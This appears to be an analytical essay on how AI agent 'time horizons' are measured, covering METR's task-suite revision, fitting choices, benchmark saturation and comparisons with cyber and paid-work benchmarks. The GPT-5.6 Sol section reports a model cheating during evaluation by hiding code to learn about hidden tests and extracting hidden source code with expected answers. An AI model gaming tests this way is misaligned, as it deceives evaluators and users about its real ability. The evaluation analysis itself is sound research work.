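Two models give only a crude estimate of a trend. METR's comparison includes six models that each had the longest measured horizon when they came out, and a straight line through all six on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 172 days on TH1 and 137 days on TH1.1. That drop is close to the size of METR's own revision. Since both lines use the same six models, the smaller number of models in METR's new fit can't explain much of its revision. The March 2023 GPT-4 and a later version from November 2023, whose horizon fell by 57%, account for almost three quarters of the change in the six-model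 slope, and GPT-5 accounts for most of the rest.

The trend since 2024 excludes both versions of GPT-4, but the revision to GPT-4o affects it in the same way. METR lowered its estimate of GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 5. The doubling time implied by GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 falls from 113 days to about 93, and the revision to GPT-4o again accounts for more than four fifths of the difference.

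The revision had the opposite effect on the most recent stretch, where it slowed the measured growth. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, released 109 days apart, the horizon more than doubled on TH1 but rose by only half on TH1.1. The implied doubling time goes from 102 days to 188. The error bars on both models are far too wide for either doubling time to mean much, but anyone looking for a speed-up or slowdown in late 2025 would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two task lists.

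### The change of software

METR switched its testing software at the same time. It replaced Vivaria, a program it built in 2023 to run agents on tasks, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The two programs give the model somewhat different prompts and tools, so part of the change in the results might come from the software rather than the tasks.

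To check, METR ran five models on the TH1 tasks in both programs and compared the scores with a paired t-test. This test takes the difference between a model's two scores on each task, which cancels out the task's difficulty, and is used to judge whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. The other three models, all from Anthropic, showed no significant difference. METR also compared scores task by task and found a significant difference on only three tasks.

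METR ran three of those models on the new suite in both programs as well, so for them it is possible to change the tasks and the software separately. The horizons are in minutes:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the horizon under both the old and the new software. The new software lowered it on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes, which seems right for most models.

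GPT-4o is the exception. Either change alone took it from about 9 minutes to 6, so the software could account for roughly 30% to 70% of its fall. Because GPT-4o is near the start of the trend since 2024, some of the drop from 109 to 89 days is probably due to Inspect rather than the tasks.

The effect of the new tasks is easier to isolate over the longer period. METR tested the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before the model was withdrawn, so the software did not change, and only the new tasks or chance differences between runs can explain why its score fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the old tasks in Vivaria, 270 on the old tasks in Inspect, and 320 on the new tasks in Inspect. Within Inspect, the new tasks raised its score by 19%, but the switch from Vivaria offset part of that gain.

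### Long tasks that nobody has timed

Adding long tasks made the task times less accurate. In TH1, METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In TH1.1, it had them for only 5 of 31 and used estimates for the other 26. The tasks that METR did time are mostly short. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that three quarters of the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks with measured lengths take less than 1.3 hours.

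METR checked the earlier estimates against measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 8 hours could easily take 2 hours or 32. A single person's measured time is also imprecise, with about 80% of those times within a factor of three. Very few of the tasks that somebody finished under timed conditions are long, so the check can't show whether the estimates are equally good for a 20-hour task.

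Errors of this kind don't cancel out among the longest tasks. If two tasks both really take 8 hours, but one is estimated at 24 hours and the other at 3, the first ends up among the longest in the suite and the second near the middle. The longest tasks are therefore likely to include many overestimates, and a model that passes the first task gets credit for 24 hours of work. Older models fail such tasks anyway, so the error mainly raises the newest models' horizons and makes progress look faster.

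In the first of two tests of the size of this effect, METR capped its estimates of task length at 8 hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The test is rough because some of the capped tasks probably do take longer than 8 hours, and the estimates for some tasks of moderate length may also be too high.

The second method, called SIMEX, adds more random error to the task lengths, records how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026, SIMEX reduced the horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that figure and says it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference.

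If a 30% reduction applied to Opus 4.5, its TH1.1 horizon would fall from 320 minutes to 224. That is six doublings above GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 164 days instead of 151. The missing human times could therefore affect the trend about as much as the change of task list did. SIMEX also can't detect the consistent misjudgement of long tasks that Cunningham warned about, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction.

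### A suite without a sampling rule

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that this changed the trend. It calls this a natural consequence of updating its pool of tasks "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considers the new suite an improvement that justifies a slight change in what it measures. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the doubling times of 165 days and 131 days were measured on different, though overlapping, sets of tasks, so the second does not simply correct the first. Nobody has said exactly what work either set represents.

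METR points out that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but it only just does. The comparison is also hard to interpret because of how METR calculates these intervals. A program draws task families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve again and repeats the process many times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

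This procedure, known as a bootstrap, shows how much the result might vary if METR made a completely new set of tasks of the same kind. But 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so the results should have moved much less than the interval allows. The bootstrap also draws only from tasks METR already has, so the interval can't include the effect of adding a type of work that is missing from the suite.

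Small changes to the task list can greatly change a single model's measured horizon. METR recalculated its results without the 34 publicly available tasks, in case developers had trained on them. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed one of them in every run, while Opus 4.5 had never passed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR instead suspects that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems, such as making a program run faster, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests.

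*Think Fast* reports a similar result for a different ability. It estimates time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Adding agentic tasks with many steps shortened the estimated doubling time by about 50 days, to 319 days. Doubling times for separate task categories ranged from 246 to 387 days. The interval around the 319-day estimate runs from 155 to 612 days, and some categories contain few benchmarks, so the differences may partly be noise.

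Kwa concedes in his January note for METR that the distribution of tasks behind the suite is not well defined, and that different reasonable ways of extending it could give quite different trends. For example, all of the suite's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR would have to decide whether month-long tasks should include work with other people before it could say what a one-month horizon means.

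A proper sampling rule would start with a defined population of work, such as every job that engineers at a chosen set of software companies completed in one year. Before running any model, the designers would group those jobs by length and draw a fixed number at random from each group. They would also have to decide how much weight to give each group, because short jobs vastly outnumber long ones, and time people the same way for every task. If a task turned out to be broken, they would replace it with another random draw from the same group, regardless of the effect on the scores.

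The mix of difficulty among tasks of similar length also matters. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyzes about 66,000 runs from METR's two suites, and its conclusions depend on the distribution of difficulty staying the same as tasks get longer. METR assembles its suites from whatever tasks pass its quality checks, so the distribution may change with length. It could also change if tasks were drawn at random, but the change would then reflect the work itself rather than METR's choices.

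Many of the sampled jobs would be impossible to turn into test tasks, so the designers would need to publish how many they discarded and what those jobs were like. If they discarded 80% of the long jobs but only 20% of the short ones, readers would know that the horizon is little evidence about long work in general. This process would be expensive, and people would still disagree about which jobs to sample from. Someone worried about automated AI research would want jobs from AI laboratories, while someone forecasting the effect on employment would want a much wider range.

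An easier safeguard is to test old models on every new task list and publish both sets of results, as METR did in January. Outsiders could not have worked out where the faster trend came from without the old GPT-4 values beside the new ones. Retesting gets harder with time, though. METR reran fewer than half of its earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

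## What happens when models outgrow the tasks

By June 2026, three new models had passed so many of TH1.1's longest tasks that METR could no longer estimate the models' time horizons with any precision.

A suite in this state is saturated. On most benchmarks saturation is easy to spot, because scores bunch up below a ceiling. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and they can't go much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A time horizon has no such ceiling, so as models run out of tasks to fail, the estimate keeps climbing and its error bars widen.

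### Why the estimate becomes unstable

Finding where a model's success curve crosses 50% requires shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. If a model passes more than half of the tasks near that limit, the crossing point lies beyond the longest task, and the fitting program has to extrapolate. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting horizon would be infinite.

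Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are five that take 16 hours each, and the evaluators already know that the curve has a slope of 0.6. The horizon then depends on how many of the five the model passes:

| Tasks passed out of five | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 hours |
| 3 | 26 hours |
| 4 | 79 hours |
| 5 | no upper limit |

Each extra pass multiplies the horizon by about three. In a real fit, the shorter tasks also constrain the curve, so each extra pass still raises the horizon, but by less.

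The estimated horizon also depends on the slope. With four passes out of five, it is 79 hours if the slope is 0.6 and 47 hours if the slope is 0.9. Evaluators have to estimate the slope mostly from shorter tasks, so a model's results on ten-minute tasks affect whether its horizon is one working week or two.

Running the long tasks more often doesn't help much, since six runs of a 20-hour task are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases. A curve like METR's would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

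### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, published on 20 February 2026, was about 14.5 hours. This was more than double the horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the mood among people who follow the graph as going from "feverish to panicked".

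The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 hours to nearly 98. It is this wide because Opus 4.6 failed only a few of the long tasks in TH1.1. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that one task more or fewer might have changed the estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Aigazine, a news site, misread the wide interval as a sign of how much sustained AI work varies with the complexity of the task.

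On 3 March METR corrected the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks and the runs were the same as before. The change came from removing the fitting program's penalty on steep curves. Until then, the program had maximized

$$10\sum w\,\big[S\log p+(1-S)\log(1-p)\big]-b^2$$

Here *S* is the share of runs that succeeded on a task, *p* is the success rate the curve predicts, *w* is the task's weight and *b* is the slope. The sum rewards a good match between *p* and *S*, and the last term is the penalty. For a strong model, most of the data are successes to the left of the crossing point, so flattening the curve moves the crossing point to the right. METR fixed the problem by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

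The penalty was a mistake, but defensible choices can change the result just as much. In a METR (2026) analysis from later that month, Alexander Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

This happens because a logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, and the fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure adds 6.9 points to the penalty if the curve predicted a 99.9% chance of success, but only 3.0 if it predicted 95%. When a model occasionally fails an easy task, a flatter curve therefore fits better, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Only Opus 4.6 showed a substantial drop in this experiment. For weaker models, failures on long tasks keep the right-hand side of the curve from shifting.

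Barry then fitted the Opus 4.6 data in eleven other ways. One version capped the success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Others used curves of a different shape or averaged the success rate over tasks of similar length. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. To compare the methods, he hid one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the hidden results. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

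Barry also combined several curves with SIMEX, the method that tries to remove the effect of errors in the human times. The four curves that gave a usable 50% horizon then agreed fairly closely, ranging from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes, so I think 12 hours is more likely too high than too low. But all four results rely on the same assumptions about the errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

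Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that a shared slope works better, then improved on it by letting the curve bend in the same places for every model. But much of their improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the suite has plenty of both shorter and longer tasks. Better statistics can't do much for a model whose horizon is near the edge of the suite's range of task lengths.

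### Claude Mythos Preview

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph. It put the horizon at "at least 16 hours" rather than giving an exact figure, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added the warning about values above 16 hours to its tracker. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long.

The interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so "at least 16 hours" is not a firm lower bound. The interval also overlaps almost entirely with the one for Opus 4.6, so these figures can't be used to work out how much better Mythos Preview is. The two models aren't necessarily equally good, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, which makes a comparison between two of them more precise than either estimate alone.

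The difference between 16 hours and 55 is large for a forecaster, since it amounts to 1.8 doublings, or about eight months at the rate METR measured on TH1.1 for models since 2023. Lee concluded in April, before the Mythos result, that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of recent months was real or a statistical artifact, and the Mythos figure didn't help settle the question.

The long-run trend is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual models' horizons were much less robust. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.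 The reanalysis tested the effect of errors in human times, not the shortage of long tasks. But it also supports the view that years of data establish the slope well enough, while the newest points are weak evidence of whether the slope has changed.

An imprecise estimate can still be enough to check a forecast. *Think Fast*, the study of models that must answer without writing out their reasoning, gave a median prediction that their time horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's new model on the same suite. The model came close to saturating the suite, so its horizon could only be estimated as between 8 minutes and an hour. Even the low end of that range is above 7 minutes, about two years before the forecast date.

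The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in the suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, but this is expensive. Lee calculates that at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Separately, Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising roughly steadily with human time beyond 30 hours, so a curve that fits today's tasks may fit month-long ones poorly.

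### GPT-5.6 Sol

Everyone agreed on what Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had done, but it was hard to fit a curve to their results. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had to decide which runs to count.

METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It counted both reward hacking and the use of methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

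METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the TH1.1 rate. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks. Most of that time is extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours.

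Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated depends on an assumption about what would have happened if it hadn't. METR's standard method is to count these runs as failures, which gives no credit for tasks that the model could have solved honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for tasks that the model may not have been able to solve without cheating.

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper limit of its horizon estimate is more than five working years. It also skews the estimate unless the model, without shortcuts, would have done about as well in the discarded runs as in the remaining ones. The model would probably have done worse, because shortcuts are most useful on tasks that are hard to solve honestly. If so, discarding removes many runs that would have failed and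 raises the estimated horizon.

Cheating should count as failure if the question is how often the model delivers the work as requested, since a forged result is useless to someone who needs that work. Someone who wants to know what the model could do if it tried should instead treat 11.3 hours as too low by an unknown amount. The standard method makes it easier to compare models over time, because METR also used it for earlier ones. But if newer models cheat more, it will make progress in ability look slower than it is.

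METR also believes that the agent's prompts and the tasks' exact wording affect how often a model cheats. A firmer instruction might therefore change the same model's measured horizon by hours. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give a better estimate than any way of sorting the existing runs. METR does not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement, and it based its risk judgement partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

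### What repeated runs show

Even a well-measured curve doesn't show how consistently a model performs on each task. An erratic model might have a 50% chance of passing every two-hour task, while a consistent model always passes half of those tasks and always fails the rest. Both would have a two-hour horizon because both succeed in 50% of runs. If each attempted every task twice, the erratic model would pass both times on 25% of the tasks and the consistent one on 50%.

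Retrying after a failure makes sense with the erratic model, provided that someone can recognize a good result, but it is pointless with the consistent model, so the user needs to find out which jobs that model can do. Real models are much closer to the consistent one, since all attempts ended the same way in 83% of cases.

Repeated runs also help show how the risk of failure changes during a long task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a human, which would give each agent a half-life. He later concluded from the shape of the curves that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. That would be encouraging for anyone hoping to delegate very long jobs, because an agent that got through the first day would be less likely to fail on the second.

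*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and half have a half-life of 16 hours, with a constant failure rate on each. The overall curve drops by 27% in the first hour but by only about 6% an hour between hours 4 and 8. By then the agent has almost no chance on the harder tasks, and nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier ones. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, even though it stays constant on every task.

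Running each task twice can test whether a model's failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, passing a task twice is as likely as passing one task of double the length. Two passes should be less likely than the one longer pass if the failure rate falls during a task, and more likely if it rises. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models measured on TH1, the results pointed to a rising rate, as would happen if mistakes compounded.

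I would treat the rising rate as tentative. On TH1.1, it disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR actually timed. It also depends on independence assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the same pattern would appear if difficulty grew faster than human time. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. I am more confident that a horizon curve alone gives no reason to expect agents to become safer as a job gets longer.

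### Can the benchmark measure reliable work?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the reaction to Mythos Preview by objecting that the graph shows only 50% success, when unreliability is the main problem with generative AI. He called the worry that Mythos had "broken" the graph a red herring, because the suite runs out of tasks only at the arbitrary 50% level and has plenty of room left at 80% and even more at 95%.

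Marcus is right that the tasks leave room to measure an 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was only about 70 minutes, and TH1.1 has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. But METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so a change in the curve's fit can affect both. Thomas Kwa explains in his January note for METR that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. Barry found that other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Using the 80% horizon therefore avoids the shortage of long tasks, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

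Kwa recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one. Nguyen and Fithian have since fitted such a curve to METR's own data, using one flexible shape for all models together, and their predictions improved at the 80% level as well.

TH1.1 has too few tasks to measure performance at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, but TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total, with lengths from a second to 30 hours. Kwa's estimate agrees with a standard calculation. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row, so showing a failure rate below 1% takes roughly 300 passes without a failure.

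To measure a 99% horizon, METR would also need tasks with almost no faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same faults would barely affect the 50% horizon.

METR has a good reason for not publishing a 99% horizon, but that reason doesn't answer Marcus's main point. METR expects high-reliability horizons to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That similarity is weak evidence, because both horizons are calculated from the same curve. If the curve's slope stays about the same from model to model, they have to rise together whatever happens at 99%. Marcus points out that there are no data at 95% or 99%, but the lack of data is equally a reason not to conclude that reliability has stalled.

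A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which *Within-task hazards* cites, estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of passing four times in a row. On TH1.1, this length was on average 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. With a slope of 0.6, it would be nearly seven times shorter if each run succeeded independently at the average rate for tasks of that length. This is some evidence that models are more dependable on the tasks they can do than one would expect from the curve alone. An employer interested in one kind of job could test this directly on a few hundred varied examples of that job, without a time horizon.

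## The same models on other kinds of work

METR's suites consist of tasks that someone can do by typing commands, and most of them are software work. A 16-hour horizon on these tasks does not show how well the same model would handle a maths contest, a travel website or a set of accounts, so in mid-2025 METR applied its method to benchmarks from nine domains.

### Mathematics and the computer screen

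Thomas Kwa writes in his January 2026 note for METR that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and works a mouse and keyboard, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. The best software horizon at the time was about an hour and a half, so the best horizon on screen tasks was one to two minutes. Kwa attributes the gap partly to poor perception. He also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

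A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If time horizons in both fields doubled every four months, screen work would trail software by about two years. If they doubled every seven months, it would trail by three to four years. These estimates assume steady growth, which may be wrong here. If agents fail mainly because they misread the screen, better vision could improve their results on many tasks at once.

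METR relied on whatever human data each benchmark came with, so it did not measure human time the same way in every domain. For AIME, an American mathematics competition, an early version of the comparison divided the average human time by the share of people who got the answer right. A problem that takes people 15 minutes and that a quarter of them solve would count as an hour. On its own suite, METR ignores failed attempts, so the same problem would count as about 15 minutes.

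Questions about videos caused more trouble. The early version apparently used the video's length as the human time, but a person with a searchable transcript answered one question about a 30-to-60-minute video in around three minutes. Models also did about equally well on short and long videos, so length doesn't measure difficulty. Problems like these can easily shift a horizon by a factor of four or ten. They are a good reason to ignore small differences between domains but are unlikely to explain the whole gap between software and screen work.

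Growth rates varied too. In the preliminary results, the horizon on maths contests had grown about 50-fold in a year, doubling about every two months. Tesla's self-driving software had improved only sixfold in three years, doubling roughly every 14 months. In the finished study, horizons on most of the coding and reasoning benchmarks doubled every two to six months. METR describes these as similar exponential trends at different levels, but a horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, compared with fourfold for one that doubles every six months.

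*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the level of the horizons. It fits METR's curve to model results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and also fits a curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves produce nearly the same ranking of models and horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model.

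The software trend seems to extend to mathematics, where a program can also check the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether the gains will generalise beyond mathematics and programming, and the early version of METR's comparison included no ordinary office work, such as law or accounting.

### When price doesn't predict success

A time horizon exists only if models do worse as tasks get longer. That condition is in doubt for SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, because a model's success rate had no relation to a job's price, a rough proxy for its length.

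The formula for the success curve shows why this makes a horizon meaningless. If price replaces human time and the slope is almost flat, at 0.05 instead of 0.6, a model that succeeds on 40% of $1,000 jobs would have a "price horizon" of under $4, because the price must be halved about eight times before the curve reaches 50%. A model that succeeds on 60% of them would have a horizon of about $276,000. The second model is better, but neither figure is believable. With a slope of exactly zero, the curve either never reaches 50% or is at 50% for every price.

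There are at least two possible explanations for the missing relation between price and success. Price may be a poor stand-in for hours, since a client may pay more because a job is urgent or because nobody took it at the first price, and neither makes the job harder for a model. In that case, human time might still predict success on the same jobs. Alternatively, hours may not predict success either, and METR's method would then fail on a set of real programming jobs similar to the tasks it was developed on. Timing engineers on a sample of the jobs would distinguish between the two explanations.

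*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human completion times from model performance, so it can trace a trend without timing people on every task. It finds that time horizons double about every six months at both 50% and 80% success. Its horizons are shorter than METR's. It puts the 50% horizon of the best models of late 2025 at about two hours, while METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. The method is much cheaper than hiring contractors, but it doesn't work for a case like SWE-Lancer because it depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for models.

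*BRIDGE* also found that OpenAI's o3 had a shorter 80% horizon than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The choice of success rate can therefore change how models rank, as well as how capable each one looks.

### A second series, from cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute keeps its own series of time horizons for tasks in which an agent must find and exploit security weaknesses. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon and stops each run after 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

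In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' time horizon on cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which means the horizon was growing nearly sixfold a year rather than nearly threefold. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed well above this trend.

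AISI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 marked a faster trend, because the suite had too few hard tasks. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons.

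The token limit thus keeps the measurement usable, but it also affects the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a task takes a human. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. On those rough figures, a cap of 2.5 million tokens starts to constrain agents on tasks of about an hour. Agents then fail long tasks because they run out of tokens, and these failures count in the fitted curve as a lack of ability.

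Raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 4.7 months. Fourteen hours is longer than the longest task AISI listed in May, so it looks like an extrapolation. Newer models made better use of the extra budget than older ones, so the trend for models of the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to 2.9.

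AISI points out that its estimate is close to METR's, which has the 80% horizon doubling every 4.2 months over a similar period. The agreement is some evidence for both estimates, because AISI used different tasks and timed different people. It is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models are largely the same, the skills are related, and AISI would have got a different number with a different cap. Cheating is also a problem, as it was for METR with GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

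Extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The need for feedback is one plausible reason progress in software and security might not carry over to work where the agent can't tell when it has gone wrong.

### Two samples of paid work

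Benchmark designers can also choose tasks based on what people are paid to do, and only later consider how long they take. OpenAI did this with GDPval, which is named after gross domestic product. According to Epoch AI, the designers picked the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, then the highest-earning occupations within them that people do mainly on a computer. This gave 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). The output is usually a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

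An expert in the occupation then sees the task and ranks two unlabelled results, one from a model and one from a human professional. If ties count as half, a score of 50% means the model wins as often as it loses, but OpenAI's headline figure counts every tie as a win for the model. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons, and in later results the top model reached roughly 74%.

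Mazeika and colleagues at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index within weeks of GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos, 3D models and small games. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

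| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals' own work, rebuilt as tasks | Finished freelance projects |
| Kind of work | 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations | Online freelance work, much of it visual |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
| What counts | Experts rank the result level with or above a professional's | A client would accept the result |
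| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both benchmarks are meant to sample economically valuable work, yet in late 2025 a reader would have concluded from the first that AI was nearly level with professionals and from the second that it could replace almost nobody. The launch scores are now old, and every model in them has successors, but the size of the gap is still worth explaining.

Task length accounts for part of the difference. Going from 7 hours to 29 is about two doublings, so with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, a model that succeeds on 47.6% of 7-hour tasks would succeed on 21% of 29-hour ones. This estimate is crude, because task lengths vary widely around the averages and experts reported their own times for GDPval, but it suggests that length alone would not bring the success rate close to 2.5%.

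The grading rule probably doesn't explain the rest. If anything, matching a professional with 14 years' experience sounds harder than satisfying a reasonable client. Flaws do count differently under the two rules, though. An expert comparing two reports may prefer the model's even if it has a mistake that someone would need to fix, while a client would send back an animation with a missing scene.

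The remaining factor, the kind of work, is probably the largest. Language models do best with text and tables, and GDPval tasks involve little else. Freelance projects often require an agent to produce something visual in specialist software and notice when it looks wrong, which is difficult given the weakness in perception that METR found on screen tasks. Neither set of tasks is a random sample of the hours people work. The freelance market consists of jobs that clients can hand to a stranger, and it leaves out most of what accountants and managers do for their own employers. GDPval has the opposite bias, towards well-paid office jobs whose results fit in a file.

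A 74% rate of wins and ties on GDPval means that graders rated the model's files at least as good as a human professional's in 74% of comparisons, not that the model can do 74% of jobs. The rate doesn't include the effort of finding the bad files, and it counts a slightly worse file the same as one with a disastrous error.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance on GDPval improved roughly linearly over time, but a forecaster who extended that line might be describing the same progress as one who extended METR's exponential. On METR's curve, each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length. With a slope of 0.6, that is about 15 percentage points per doubling while the success rate is near 50%. If the horizon doubled at a steady pace, scores on a fixed set of tasks would therefore rise in a nearly straight line until they approached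 100%.

### What the newest GDPval scores measure

The most recent scores on GDPval's tasks come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and they don't involve human professionals as the yardstick. The company's version uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

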